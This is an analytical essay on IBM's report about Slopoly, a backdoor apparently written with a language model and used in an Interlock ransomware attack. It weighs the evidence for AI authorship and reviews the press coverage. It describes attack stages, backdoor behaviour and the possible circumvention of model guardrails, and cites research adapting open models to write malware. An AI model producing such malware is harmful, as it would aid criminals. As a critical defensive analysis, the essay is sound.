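# The Slopoly case and what it shows about AI-assisted cybercrime

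## What IBM found and what it claimed

Slopoly is a backdoor, a program that gives an intruder continuing remote access to a computer. Criminals installed it on a victim's server during a ransomware attack in early 2026. It was probably written by a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to write prose and code. The name comes from IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks*, published on 12 March 2026 by X-Force, the IBM unit that investigates intrusions and sells intelligence about the attackers.

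IBM opened by calling the malware (malicious software) "relatively unspectacular", but said that the adoption of AI by high-profile criminal groups "signals the start of a fundamental shift". IBM argued, roughly, that a faster way of making malware can change cybercrime even if the malware itself stays ordinary. Its case depends on how long malware takes to write, and hardly at all on what Slopoly could do.

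### How a ransomware attack works

Ransomware is malware that encrypts a victim's files so that they cannot be read without a key, which the attackers offer to sell. The groups that use it usually also steal data and threaten to publish it. They do this because an organisation with good backups can restore its files without paying, but it cannot take back stolen records.

Interlock, the ransomware in the Slopoly case, follows this pattern. CISA's *#StopRansomware*, a July 2025 advisory by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and two other bodies, describes the extortion process. The attackers leave a ransom note that doesn't include a sum but gives the victim a code and an address on Tor, an anonymity network, where negotiations begin. They demand payment in Bitcoin and have published victims' data when they were not paid.

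Before the intruders encrypt anything, they have to get into one machine, keep their access, collect passwords, move to other machines and copy out the data the victim would least want published. Investigators measure part of this process as breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to get from the first compromised machine to another one or to higher privileges.

Attackers use a backdoor during this middle period. The backdoor is a client on the infected machine that connects to a server the attackers control. The client starts the connection because firewalls commonly block incoming connections and allow outgoing ones. Security researchers use the term command and control (C2) for the server and the protocol for sending orders through it.

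### The attack in order

The intrusion began with a trick called ClickFix. A web page shows visitors a fake CAPTCHA and quietly copies a command to their clipboard. The page tells them to prove they are human by opening the Windows Run box, pasting and pressing Enter. This starts a malicious script, so the attackers don't need a flaw in Windows or the browser. According to CISA, the FBI has also seen Interlock's operators get in by planting fake browser updates on legitimate websites they had hacked, a method the agencies called uncommon among ransomware groups.

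In this case the script installed NodeSnake, a small backdoor that IBM describes as the first stage of a larger C2 framework. NodeSnake can download and start other programs, run a command and return the output, set itself to run whenever the machine starts, update itself, or shut down. The attackers then installed InterlockRAT, a more capable backdoor from the same framework (RAT stands for remote access trojan, another term for a backdoor). InterlockRAT gives the attackers a live command line on the infected machine and can relay their traffic through it. The framework has versions in at least five programming languages, for Windows and Linux.

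The group deployed Slopoly only after these, in the later stages of the attack, and installed it through the backdoor it already had. It also brought in two legitimate programs: Advanced IP Scanner, which lists the machines on a network, and AzCopy, Microsoft's tool for copying files to its Azure cloud storage. CISA had already reported that Interlock's operators use AzCopy to upload stolen files. IBM did not name the victim or say how much data left the network.

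The attackers then deployed the Interlock ransomware inside a loader called JunkFiction. Interlock encrypts each file with a separate key, then encrypts that key with a public key. Only the matching private key, which the attackers keep, can reverse this. The ransomware skips Windows' own folders, so the machine keeps running and the victim can read the ransom note in every affected directory. IBM marked one of the ransomware's options as new, which suggests that someone is still developing it.

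### What Slopoly did

Slopoly is a script in PowerShell, the automation language built into Windows. Every 30 seconds it sent the attackers' server a "heartbeat" message with the computer's name and public address, the user's name and whether the script was running with administrator rights. Every 50 seconds it checked for a new command, ran any it found through the Windows command line and sent back the result. A scheduled task kept the script going, and it logged its activity. IBM said it kept the group's access to the infected server open for more than a week. The investigators could not recover any of the commands, so nobody outside the group knows what the attackers did with Slopoly in that time.

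None of these functions was new to the attackers. NodeSnake could already run a command and return the output, and InterlockRAT could do much more. The group would probably have kept its access to the network without Slopoly. IBM called the script "mediocre at best" and inferred from its late arrival and the presence of the other backdoors that the group was likely testing a new tool on a real victim.

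A comment in the code labels the script a "Polymorphic C2 Persistence Client". Polymorphic malware changes its own code to avoid being matched to known samples, but Slopoly cannot do that. IBM thinks the script came from a builder, a program that generates copies of malware with different settings and function names, but the investigators did not find the builder. Criminals used such programs long before LLMs. The name Slopoly looks like a joke on the false label, combining "slop", slang for careless AI output, with "polymorphic".

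IBM concluded that an AI had probably written Slopoly, based on that label, the abundant comments and a few other features typical of machine-written code. It could not tell which model the group had used, though the quality suggested to its analysts "a less advanced model". Commercial LLMs generally come with guardrails, meaning training and filters that should make them refuse harmful requests. Slopoly's variable names made its malicious purpose plain, so the analysts inferred that any guardrails the model had must have failed.

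### Who Hive0163 are

Hive0163 is IBM's name for the criminals behind this attack and several other large ones with Interlock ransomware. IBM describes the group as a cluster of changing subgroups that share private malware and crypters (programs that disguise malware from antivirus software), some of it probably written by members. IBM suspects the group has ties to developers who once worked with an older group it tracks as ITG23, and to another ransomware operation, Rhysida. Hive0163 also reportedly sometimes buys access to networks from brokers who specialise in breaking into them.

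Sophos, by contrast, describes Interlock as apparently a small, dedicated team that develops its own malware and carries out its own attacks. Health-ISAC's *Threat Actor Profile* (2026), from a body that shares threat information among health organisations, likewise calls it a closed group. This sets it apart from gangs that rent their ransomware to outsiders as part of cybercrime-as-a-service, the wider market in which criminals sell or rent tools, access and labour. IBM may not be describing quite the same people, since it cautions that attacks with this framework may end in ransomware other than Interlock. The link to Rhysida is also tentative. In a separate report on the two operations, IBM quotes Cisco's Talos researchers, who thought with low confidence that Interlock had grown out of Rhysida.

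The descriptions agree that these people could write malware before they had an LLM to help them. If a model wrote Slopoly, it saved experienced criminals work. The case is therefore not evidence that AI turns novices into ransomware operators.

IBM counted around 80 victims that Interlock claimed on its leak site in 2025, most of them in the United States. The Record's *Interlock ransomware gang exploited Cisco firewall zero-day weeks before disclosure* describes Interlock's attack on the city of St. Paul, Minnesota, which struggled for weeks to recover and needed the National Guard. Other Interlock attacks hit DaVita, a dialysis company, and one of the largest health systems in Ohio, and exposed the health information of millions of people.

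Six days after the Slopoly report, AWS's *Amazon threat intelligence teams identify Interlock ransomware campaign targeting enterprise firewalls* showed what the group could do without any visible help from AI. Interlock had been exploiting a critical flaw in Cisco's firewall management software since 26 January 2026. Cisco disclosed the flaw on 4 March, so for about five weeks the group had a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers use before the maker has a fix for it. Amazon's researchers learned much of the rest from a server the group had misconfigured, which exposed its whole toolkit. The toolkit included a backdoor written in both JavaScript and Java, so if a defender found one version, the other would still work.

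Slopoly was a minor tool compared with the group's zero-day and its custom framework in several languages, and it may have remained so. Health-ISAC still listed Interlock as active in August 2026. Its summary of the group's usual tools names NodeSnake, Interlock RAT and PowerShell backdoors in general, but not Slopoly. The omission is weak evidence, because much of the profile relies on material from 2025.

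### The claims IBM drew from it

IBM used this one script to make several claims about the future of cybercrime and of the companies that fight it. The claims need different kinds of evidence, and some could be right even if others are wrong.

IBM's broadest claim is that serious criminal groups are adopting AI. It wrote of "groups" in the plural, but its own investigation covered one. For evidence about others, it cited Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 750 incidents that the company's Unit 42 team handled in 2025. In one ransomware case, the team recovered attack scripts whose thorough comments and templated variants looked AI-assisted. From this and its own case, IBM concluded that AI-generated malware "could soon become a predominant part of cybercrime actors' arsenals". The prediction is hedged, but it can be checked by counting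 how much of the malware criminals use is AI-generated. IBM was careful about Hive0163 itself, saying the group might still be in an early phase of adoption. A single trial run is weak evidence of adoption, much weaker than repeated use would be.

IBM also claims that Slopoly shows criminals can develop new malware "in a fraction of the time it used to take". No measurement supports this claim. The investigators recovered neither the builder nor the server's software, and had no way of knowing how long the group spent on either. They had only the general observation that LLMs have made software much cheaper to develop over the past year, and the reasonable assumption that the same is true of malware.

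IBM then made a broader claim, reaffirming the view of Palo Alto Networks that AI reduces the time an operator needs "to develop and execute an attack". But saving time on development does not necessarily save time on execution. In the Slopoly attack, the group deployed the new backdoor after the break-in, through a backdoor it already had, so any time the model saved did not get the group into the network sooner.

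IBM expects AI to act as a "force multiplier" for attackers, in what it called "a numbers game", but does not yet expect noticeably more sophisticated malware. It distanced itself from the "doom and gloom" hype about AI malware of earlier years, and agreed with Palo Alto Networks that such malware is not a technically new or sophisticated threat. But it added that attackers often succeed without fancy techniques, and that underestimating the effect of sheer numbers is one of the biggest mistakes a defender can make.

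IBM's argument implies that there will be plenty of mediocre malware, so Slopoly's poor quality does not count against it. That is a fair position, but it means that no sample, however clumsy, could refute the argument. Only counts could do so, whether of new malware, attacks, victims, or detections in telemetry, the records that a security company's products send back from customers' machines. If AI multiplies what attackers can do, some of those numbers should rise by more than they would have without it.

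The most original part of the report concerns attribution, or working out who is behind an attack. Analysts rely heavily on malware for this, and they also judge a group's abilities by the tools it builds. Writing a backdoor by hand takes effort, so criminals reuse their code, and when the same code turns up at two victims, the same people probably attacked both. IBM expects a rise in "ephemeral malware", which a group might use once and then have a model write afresh. Two attacks by one group would then share no code. Unrelated criminals who ask similar models for similar programs may also get similar results, and the resemblance would be weak evidence of who was behind them. IBM added that signs of AI authorship are fairly easy to see in a script like Slopoly but much harder to find in compiled programs, which consist of machine code.

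The logic is sound as far as it goes, but malware code is only one of the clues that identify a group. Slopoly was new and matched no known malware, but it appeared alongside NodeSnake, InterlockRAT and Interlock ransomware, all of which IBM already associated with Hive0163. AWS tied its own discovery to Interlock by the ransom note, the negotiation site and the way the group numbers its victims. An extortionist has to be recognisable to get paid, and a threat to publish is more credible from a gang known to have done it. Ephemeral malware would hinder attribution most when investigators find only a backdoor, for instance when defenders stop the attack before any ransom note appears.

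IBM argued from the same premise that defenders should prioritise behaviour-based detection over signature-based detection. Signature-based detection recognises malware by matching its code, or a file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from the contents), to known samples. Behaviour-based detection identifies it by what it does on a machine. A new backdoor matches no known sample, but it still has to call its server and run commands. Signatures were already failing against Interlock, however. AWS found that the group altered most of the scripts and programs it sent to different targets, so tools with identical functions had different hashes. Amazon's researchers did not connect this practice with AI, though an LLM may make such variation easier or more thorough.

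Finally, IBM calls AI-generated malware such as Slopoly the first stage of an arms race between attackers and defenders. A model wrote some or all of Slopoly's code before the attack but had no role once the script was running. IBM forecasts that the second stage will bring AI-integrated malware, which calls a language model while it runs, and agentic attacks, in which an AI system chooses and carries out a series of steps with little human direction. In both, a model makes decisions during the attack, whereas Slopoly waited for a person to send each command.

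The dates do not quite fit the sequence in time that the word "stage" suggests. In November 2025, some months before the Slopoly attack, Geller (2025) reported in *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* that Google had found at least five malware families that use AI to change themselves and hide from defenders. IBM listed several such programs, but attributed them to highly capable, well-resourced actors or described them as proofs of concept. Its stages make more sense as a forecast of how AI use will spread among ordinary criminals, with the simplest use taken up first and the harder ones later.

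IBM expects attackers' progress to depend on which models they can access. States may have their own AI systems. Well-funded criminals can pay for commercial services, or steal access to them, and try to get around the safeguards. Most other attackers will probably use free, anonymous services or run models on their own machines, where no provider monitors them. IBM warned that releasing capable models without adequate safeguards could open a "Pandora's box". It gave no dates, saying only that criminals would adopt the newer techniques "at varying timelines".

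## What one investigated attack can prove

IBM's forecasts start from a single script and the inference that a language model wrote it. One well-investigated attack can establish that something happened at least once, but not how often it happens or whether it is becoming more common. Even the claim that a language model wrote Slopoly needs checking, because nobody outside the group saw the code being written. IBM's analysts judged its origin from the finished script's style.

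### The signs of AI authorship

IBM said its analysis "strongly suggests" that an LLM developed the script. The company named six signs: extensive comments, logging, error handling, accurately named variables, an unused function, and a comment that calls the script polymorphic. A sign is good evidence only if it is much more common in machine-written code than in human code, so a habit common in both proves little.

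The comments are a reasonable sign that an LLM wrote the code. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) compared hard-to-read code from humans and LLMs and found that the human samples more often lacked comments, while the LLM samples more often had redundant ones. In *MultiAIGCD* (2025), a dataset of solutions to programming problems, the median human program had one comment line. But a few of the human programs had an extreme number of comments, so some people do comment heavily. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) describes an entry in a competition to detect machine-written code. Its detector misclassified GPT-4 code with wordy comments as human because it looked like a tutorial, and misclassified a terse human function without comments as machine-written.

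Criminals also have a reason to remove comments from a script they install on a victim's machine, because comments help investigators. Slopoly's author left them in. That is consistent with someone pasting in a model's output, but also with a group testing an unfinished tool, which is what IBM thought was happening.

Logging and error handling are weaker signs. *Show and Tell* (2025) reviews studies that found measurable differences between human and LLM code in documentation and in how well programs cope when something goes wrong. But logging and error handling are ordinary good practice. A backdoor that has to run unattended for days needs error handling whoever writes it, and a detailed log is useful to anyone testing a new tool.

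Clear variable names are weak evidence that a model wrote a script, and may be getting weaker. *code_transformed* (2025) found that most LLMs avoid single-letter names and names ending in digits, and that such names have also been declining in public code. The study suggests that human programmers may be adopting the models' naming style. Clear names stand out more in malware because its writers often scramble names to slow down analysis. But they show only that nobody disguised the script, which could be true whether a person or a model wrote it.

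The unused function was for jitter, which in C2 software means random variation in the timing of messages to the server. IBM thought it might be a leftover from several rounds of revision with a model. The readability study gives this some support, since it found redundant variables in LLM code. But programmers also abandon half-finished features, and jitter could have been a setting in the builder that the group had switched off for this copy.

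IBM called the "polymorphic" comment another strong indicator, and said that AI-generated software tends to be described as more advanced than it is. This is the most distinctive of the six signs. But people who sell malware also exaggerate, and a model may have repeated a word from the request. The label may even be loosely true of the whole system, since a programmer might call a builder "polymorphic" if it varies each copy.

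The six signs overlap, so together they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The usual way to combine evidence is to start with the odds that a model wrote the script and, for each sign, multiply them by the sign's frequency in AI code divided by its frequency in human code. Suppose, for illustration, that comments, logging, error handling and clear names were each twice as common in AI code. The odds would rise sixteenfold if the four were independent, but would only double if they all came from a single habit of tidiness, which most models and some people have.

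IBM's conclusion probably rests as much on the prior odds that a script like Slopoly came from a model as on the script's style. Anna Pham, an analyst at the security company Huntress, told IT Brew (2026) that she was already seeing AI-assisted backdoors written as scripts, but that complex malware in languages such as Go and Rust still needed a lot of tuning by the attacker. Slopoly, a simple PowerShell script from early 2026, is the kind of malware most likely to come from a model, whatever its comments look like. IBM's "likely" is therefore fair, though "strongly suggests" slightly overstates what the stylistic signs show on their own.

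### How well style identifies a machine

Larger studies confirm that AI-generated code has a style of its own. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) found that in every programming language it tested, AI-generated code was statistically closer to other AI-generated code than to human code, whichever model wrote it. Judging a single file is harder. The detector in *From Tokens to Files* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of 19,445 files from code repositories created before 2022. In the main test, at a setting that allowed 1% false alarms, it caught only about half of the files in which a model had played a part. It did well on files that a model had written from scratch and much worse on files where a model had completed or edited a person's code.

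IBM could not tell how much of the work on Slopoly was done by a model. A model may have written the whole script from one request. Or the criminals may have written a backdoor themselves and asked a model to tidy it, so that the model added the comments and error handling but they did most of the work. The script would look much the same to an analyst in both cases, but the model would have saved the criminals far more time in the first.

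*AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason for caution. The researchers assembled two million code samples, including output from 77 models, and found that detectors were "far below practical usability", particularly on unfamiliar languages and kinds of program and on code of mixed authorship. The samples cover nine languages, but not PowerShell. IBM's analysts have expertise in malware that these detectors lack, but IBM gave no figure for how often such judgments are right.

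IBM uploaded a redacted copy of the script to VirusTotal, a service for sharing suspicious files, so other researchers can examine it, but they would also be judging its style. Records of how the attackers worked would be better evidence. IBM had none, but Amazon's researchers had some in another case. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes a server on which a criminal had left AI-generated attack plans and working notes, alongside code with many of the usual signs of AI generation.

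The ransomware case that IBM cites in support is not proof either. Palo Alto Networks also judged by style, and it described features of those scripts only as "consistent with AI-assisted development". If style is misleading, both attributions could be wrong for the same reason. Judging by style can also miss AI authorship, as with VoidLink, a malware framework whose AI origin was not evident from its code.

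### The model and its guardrails

From the script's variable names, IBM inferred that any guardrails, "if present, were successfully circumvented". The words "if present" matter because the model may have had no guardrails to circumvent. In *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware*, Pianese, Orbinato and colleagues (2026) adapted permissive open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to write malware in PowerShell, the language used for Slopoly. They ran the generated malware in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and compared the malicious events it caused in the operating system with those caused by real malware. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of events two programs have in common by the number that either one triggers. The median was 84.5%, and 48.4% of the generated samples matched the real ones completely.

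A group with a model like that has no guardrails to bypass, and IBM expects most attackers to rely on options that include self-hosted models.

Even if the group used a commercial model, someone could have asked it for remote administration software, which does many of the same things as a backdoor, and renamed the variables later. The case is therefore not a documented failure of any company's safeguards, and it provides very little evidence of how well they work.

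The inference that a "less advanced model" wrote Slopoly is weaker still. The quality of the output depends on the request as well as the model. Agnes Ramos-Beauchamp, a malware analyst at IBM, told IT Brew to expect more sophisticated scripts "as models improve and attackers become better at prompting them". If she is right, poor prompting is one possible reason Slopoly is mediocre. Even an excellent model will probably write a basic backdoor if asked for one. Simple code is not unique to weak models, either. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, every model wrote functions about half as long and half as complex as the human ones.

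The polymorphic label is the best support for IBM's view. If the criminals asked for polymorphic malware and got Slopoly, the model failed at the task, but nobody outside the group knows what they asked for.

Researchers can sometimes identify a model from the style of its code. *Code Fingerprints* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude tended to use longer names than ChatGPT did, and that ChatGPT put a larger share of its comments at the ends of lines. Researchers in a laboratory know which models could have written the code and have many samples from each, whereas IBM had a single script that someone may have edited.

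### What nobody recovered

The investigators did not have the builder, so they could not see how much of the system a model had written or whether the builder really produced varied copies. All they had of the server's software was a picture of its login page from a user on X. The script kept a detailed log, but IBM did not explain why the log did not help recover the attackers' commands. With those commands, the investigators could have determined whether the group used Slopoly for anything important or only checked that it worked.

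Nobody has the prompts or any record of the development, so IBM's "fraction of the time" claim is an inference from the falling cost of software in general. It is reasonable to infer that development was faster, but not how much faster. Measuring the time saved would have to include the builder, the server and the hours people spent testing and correcting what the model wrote.

Slopoly would have been a small job even without AI, because a program that reports to a server, fetches a command and runs it is modest work for people who have already built several better ones. Suppose it would have taken them two days and a model cut this to two hours. That would save less than two days in an operation that lasts weeks. The saving becomes large only if the group does this repeatedly or uses a model for much harder programs.

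Later accounts state the claim more firmly without adding evidence. *Inside Interlock Ransomware Operations*, a blog post from the security company ExtraHop, says that AI-generated malware shrinks development "from months down to days". IBM gave no figures in months or days, and months would be unusually long for a script like this one. IBM's own language also became more confident. IBM X-Force's *Interlock and Rhysida within the ransomware ecosystem*, which SOC Prime's *Interlock and Rhysida* (2026) summarised on 16 June, concludes that the increase in AI-generated malware "has driven down the cost of malware development significantly". The IBM report is a long and careful study of who shares code with whom, but it contains no costs or development times.

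### The attack without Slopoly

The group's other attacks offer a rough comparison for judging whether this one would have gone differently without Slopoly. In an early Interlock case from 2024, Cisco Talos found that about 17 days passed between the first compromise and the ransomware. Forescout, a security company that reviewed the group's first year, put the average at 15 to 24 days, with data theft usually three or four days before the encryption. So the group could already stay inside a network for more than a week. Forescout also counted four versions of the group's main backdoor, in PowerShell, Java, JavaScript and PHP, so the group already had a backdoor in PowerShell, the language Slopoly uses.

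A closer comparison comes from March 2026. Sophos' *Interlock ransomware gang creates volatile situation* describes an attack that also began with ClickFix. The intruders secured lasting access to the first machine within half an hour, then did nothing for about a day. They then looked for privileged accounts and, just over 26 hours after breaking in, moved to a domain controller, the server that manages accounts on a Windows network. Over the following days they stole data and locked the victim out of its hypervisors, the software that runs its virtual machines.

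Sophos does not mention Slopoly or the attackers using any AI tool. AI appears in its account only because the employee had reached the compromised website through a ChatGPT search. The longest delay in reaching the domain controller came from the attackers taking a day off, and writing malware faster would not have shortened it.

The Sophos case shows that the group could, in the same few months, carry an attack through to the end with its usual tools. Those tools were already working in the Slopoly attack, so the result would most likely have been the same without the new script. The comparison is not a controlled experiment, because the two victims had different networks and some of the machines in the Sophos case had no protection.

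A spare backdoor has some value as redundancy, which AWS compares to buying insurance. If defenders had found and removed NodeSnake and InterlockRAT, an unfamiliar script might have kept the group in the network. IBM does not report that this happened, but without the commands nobody can rule it out. The group may also have learned something from the trial that helped it later, but there is little sign of that so far. IBM's June study does not include Slopoly in its list of notable tools from the group's staging servers, though the list is not exhaustive. Its account of IBM X-Force's own case from early 2026 mentions NodeSnake, InterlockRAT and the ransomware, but not Slopoly.

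### What Interlock had without visible AI

Amazon's findings of 18 March 2026 better show what makes this group dangerous. The Cisco flaw was in the console administrators use to manage their firewalls, and it let an outsider run code there with full privileges and without a password. AWS counted 36 days of exploitation before the disclosure. In the same post, AWS also mentions "a week's head start", and Sophos puts the lead at two weeks, but AWS's own dates support 36 days. Cisco later confirmed that attackers had exploited the flaw, The Record reported. Unlike Slopoly, an unknown flaw of this kind can get a group into networks it could not otherwise enter.

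Amazon's researchers obtained the toolkit by posing as a victim. They sent the reply that a compromised machine would have sent, and the group's server responded with instructions to fetch the next program. The server that supplied that program also held the rest of the toolkit, including the equivalent backdoors in JavaScript and Java, a script that inventoried Windows machines across a network, a backdoor that ran only in memory, and a script that set up relay servers to hide the attackers' location. IBM expects AI to bring disposable malware, but Interlock was already altering most of its files for each target.

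AWS does not attribute any of this to AI. Only weeks earlier, the same Amazon team had described AI-written code in the FortiGate case, listing signs such as comments that merely restate a function's name and more effort spent on formatting than on functionality. The team knew what to look for and would probably have mentioned such signs if it had found them here.

But AI may have helped in ways that left no trace. The group had obfuscated its JavaScript backdoor to make the code hard to read, and other tools were compiled programs. Obfuscation and compilation can both remove the comments and names that reveal a model's involvement. LLMs are also good at translating a working program into a second language. Forescout's four versions date from 2025 or earlier, well before Slopoly, but that is only weak evidence against AI help because criminals had LLMs then too.

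AI's visible contribution to Interlock is therefore one minor backdoor in a toolkit that was formidable without it. AI may have added little else, or a great deal that nobody can see. If it added a great deal, IBM could well be right about the group, but Slopoly would not be the evidence for it.

### Quality and cost

Slopoly can be "unspectacular" and still signal a "fundamental shift". The first description is about what the script can do, and the second is about how cheaply criminals can make such scripts and how many of them do. Spam changed email for everyone because sending a message costs almost nothing, even though hardly any single message is clever. Mediocre backdoors could change cybercrime in the same way.

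But two statements can be compatible without the first supporting the second. If AI is transforming how ransomware groups work, investigators would expect to find scripts like Slopoly. They would also expect to find them if criminals use AI for odd jobs, as many other programmers do, and attack about as many victims as they would have anyway. In the arithmetic used above for the signs of authorship, the factor is close to one, so finding the script barely changes the odds between these two possibilities.

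The case does count against the view that established ransomware groups have no use for AI-written tools. If IBM is right about who wrote the code, at least one such group thought one was worth trying on a real victim. To support the larger claim, IBM would need evidence that is more likely if the shift is real, such as Hive0163 using a freshly written backdoor for each victim, or the same number of people running many more attacks.

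## How the security press and analysts responded

The security press covered IBM's report widely in March 2026 but added little evidence. The outlets that described the malware in detail relied on IBM's reading of the script, even though IBM had put a redacted copy on VirusTotal for others to examine. The number of articles therefore doesn't make IBM's findings more certain. The coverage does show how readers interpreted IBM's claims that the malware was mediocre and that it signalled a fundamental shift, and how often writers left out IBM's word "likely".

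### The shift or the mediocrity

CIO Dive, a news site for technology executives, opened its article with "prolific cybercrime gangs" that had begun using AI to help them generate malware, and only then mentioned that the malware was unspectacular. The plural "gangs" has some basis in IBM's wording, but IBM had investigated one group. The article left out "likely" when it described who or what wrote the code. CIO Dive also wrote that AI was helping hackers "dramatically speed up their attack timelines", although IBM had not measured any timeline.

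CIO Dive added a criticism that IBM had not made, saying that reports like this one illustrate the "continuing failure of AI companies" to stop their models from facilitating crimes. Slopoly is a poor example of that failure because the model may have had no guardrails, though the criticism may be true in general.

IT Brew, a newsletter for IT staff, covered the story four days later and led with the weak code. It presented the code's mediocrity as the good news and the speed of development as the bad news, which is close to the balance of IBM's own report. The Hacker News (2026) was similarly balanced. It called the malware "suspected" AI work, quoted "unspectacular" in its second paragraph, and ended with IBM's statement that such malware is not a new or sophisticated threat technically. Its headline was less precise, referring to "Ransomware Attacks" when IBM had described Slopoly in only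 one attack.

*AI-assisted Slopoly malware powers Hive0163’s ransomware campaigns* (Paganini, 2026) reported that an LLM had probably written the script but omitted IBM's view that the script was poor, including the words "unspectacular" and "mediocre". The headline makes a strong claim, which is wrong because the attack was well under way before the group installed Slopoly.

### How "likely" became "confirmed"

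News headlines presented AI authorship as fact, even when the articles called it likely. BleepingComputer, a security news site that many others copy, called the malware "AI-generated" in its headline but "likely created using generative AI tools" in its first sentence, according to the copy in Fixed Intel's *AI-generated Slopoly malware used in Interlock ransomware attack*. SC Media's *AI-generated malware Slopoly used in Interlock ransomware attacks*, a short brief based on the BleepingComputer article, kept "believed to be" but wrongly described several attacks and "servers" when there was one of each. The teiss article *Cyber criminals observed using AI-generated malware in ransomware attacks* states AI authorship as fact in its headline and opening sentence, and says "likely" only in the second paragraph.

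Some outlets were more careful about attributing the malware to AI. Hive Pro (2026), a security company, told its customers that researchers believed the malware "may have been developed" with AI help. VPN Central's *IBM links likely AI-generated Slopoly malware to Interlock ransomware attack* explained that IBM had found strong signs of AI-assisted development, but that these did not make it certain an AI wrote the script.

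The hedge disappeared completely in a database that people may use to count such cases. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports of harm involving AI. Its entry, *AI-Generated Slopoly Malware Used in Hive0163 Ransomware Attacks* (2026), has a summary labelled "AI generated", which states without qualification that criminals developed Slopoly with large language models and deployed it in "attacks". A second machine-written passage explains that the monitor classed the case as an incident, where harm has happened, rather than a hazard, because the use of AI "directly led to harm". That is a strong claim, since the group already had two other backdoors in the attack and would probably have succeeded anyway. The page warns that its contents are not the OECD's official views, but statistics that count the entry will not include that warning.

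Coverage further removed from IBM's report contained larger errors. Quantum Zeitgeist's *IBM Reports AI-Generated Malware Accelerates Hacking Activity* called Slopoly an "autonomously coded backdoor", though IBM had suggested several rounds of LLM-assisted revision, which normally involve a person giving instructions. Daily Security Review's *Slopoly Malware Linked to Interlock Ransomware Attack* said the case showed how AI may make malware "more sophisticated", which is roughly the opposite of what IBM found.

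Other pages linked the malware to specific victims, although IBM named none. The full title of Rankiteo's *DaVita and Texas Tech University System* also describes the Slopoly attack, as if those two organisations had suffered it. Aviatrix, a network security vendor, cited the attack on Saint Paul to illustrate the threat to cities from AI-generated backdoors. Interlock did attack all three, but IBM did not connect those attacks with Slopoly or AI.

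Two articles changed "likely" to "confirmed". Tech Jacks Solutions wrote that IBM had "confirmed" the use of an AI-generated backdoor, and that the campaign "establishes" AI-assisted malware as an active tactic. In *AI-Written Malware Is Here*, Katai, an IT consultant, went further and wrote that IBM had confirmed the "first" production AI-generated malware in a live ransomware attack. The article recommends antivirus, backup and password products and discloses possible commission on them. Its text is more sober than its headline. It quotes the phrase "relatively unspectacular" and notes that the criminals were experienced and had added an AI-made tool to the ones they already had.

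IBM's report cites similar observations by Palo Alto Networks, lists earlier malware that used AI in other ways, and never claims that Slopoly was the first case of its kind. But some of its phrases are easy to misread. It calls Slopoly "novel", meaning previously unknown, describes AI-generated malware as the "first stage" of an arms race, and refers to "the start of a fundamental shift". A summary on the threat-sharing service AlienVault OTX paraphrased such phrases as "the beginning of AI adoption among cybercrime groups".

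A claim that Slopoly was the first case of its kind would also have been hard to defend. In April 2024, BleepingComputer reported on a malicious PowerShell script that looked AI-written, and that September it reported on AI-written malware in targeted attacks. FunkSec, a ransomware group with a reputation for using AI, was active more than a year before the Slopoly report.

### New comment from analysts and vendors

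IT Brew did more than most outlets by asking people for new information. IBM's Agnes Ramos-Beauchamp told it that the malware's mediocrity was "likely temporary". She expected later scripts to have better obfuscation, settings that can change while the program runs, and improved ways of avoiding detection. IBM's report had been more reserved, saying that AI was not yet likely to make malware noticeably more sophisticated. The two statements are compatible if the improvement comes later, but neither gives a date. If Ramos-Beauchamp is right about obfuscation, future scripts will lack the comments and plain variable names that led IBM to suspect an LLM, leaving less evidence of AI authorship.

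She also said that X-Force had seen attackers increasingly use AI to generate malware, automate their infrastructure and improve their phishing. This would support IBM's use of the plural "groups" much better than one script does. But she gave IT Brew no examples or numbers, so outsiders cannot tell how many cases she meant.

Anna Pham's comments gave IT Brew some evidence from outside IBM. If Huntress was also seeing AI-assisted backdoors, Slopoly was not an isolated case. But her view that complex malware still took the attacker a lot of work was based on one company's cases, and there was already at least one exception. In January 2026 the security company Check Point had described VoidLink, malware with more than 88,000 lines of code. Katai recounts that one person built it with AI tools in under a week. VoidLink shows that complex AI-written malware was possible by then, but it does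 not contradict Pham on the need for a capable attacker, because its developer worked from a structured plan.

Vendors' comments were less informative. Enterprise Security Tech's *AI-Generated Malware Slopoly Linked to Interlock Ransomware Attack* quotes Mayank Kumar, an engineer at DeepTempo, who called Slopoly "a pattern, not an anomaly" and said that novel attacks were now "likely an epidemic". He concluded that defenders need "adaptive, behavior-based systems", the kind of AI-based threat detection that DeepTempo sells.

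The interest does not make Kumar wrong, and IBM also recommends behaviour-based detection, but the argument is weak for other reasons. Kumar relied on a figure from the Zero Day Clock project that more than 60% of attacks involve previously unseen techniques. Slopoly used no such technique, and IBM described it as a new program that did familiar things. Kumar also said that the code was novel enough to evade detection, but IBM did not report what security software the server had, or whether any of it failed. One sentence of the comment, about the "initial phase of an emerging arms race", repeats IBM's report almost word for word, so the comment is not a fully independent opinion.

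In the same article, Darryl Baker of Netwrix was more measured. He agreed that AI speeds up malware development and thought the bigger risk was that attackers could test more variants. But he said that malware is rarely the root cause of a successful ransomware attack, and that most succeed because intruders gain access to accounts with excessive privileges. Netwrix sells tools for managing privileges and finding sensitive data, so this view suits its business too. It also fits what investigators found in other Interlock attacks, where the intruders looked for privileged accounts soon after getting in.

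IBM also has a commercial interest, and its report ends with an invitation to buy X-Force threat intelligence. The facts of an intrusion are still useful when they come from a company that sells security, and hardly anyone else can collect them. The commercial interest matters more when a vendor generalizes from one case to cybercrime as a whole, because readers cannot check the generalization and the vendor gains if customers are alarmed.

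### PromptLock and the withdrawn paper

Many security analysts had already grown wary of announcements about AI malware before Slopoly. Two episodes in 2025 explain much of the distrust.

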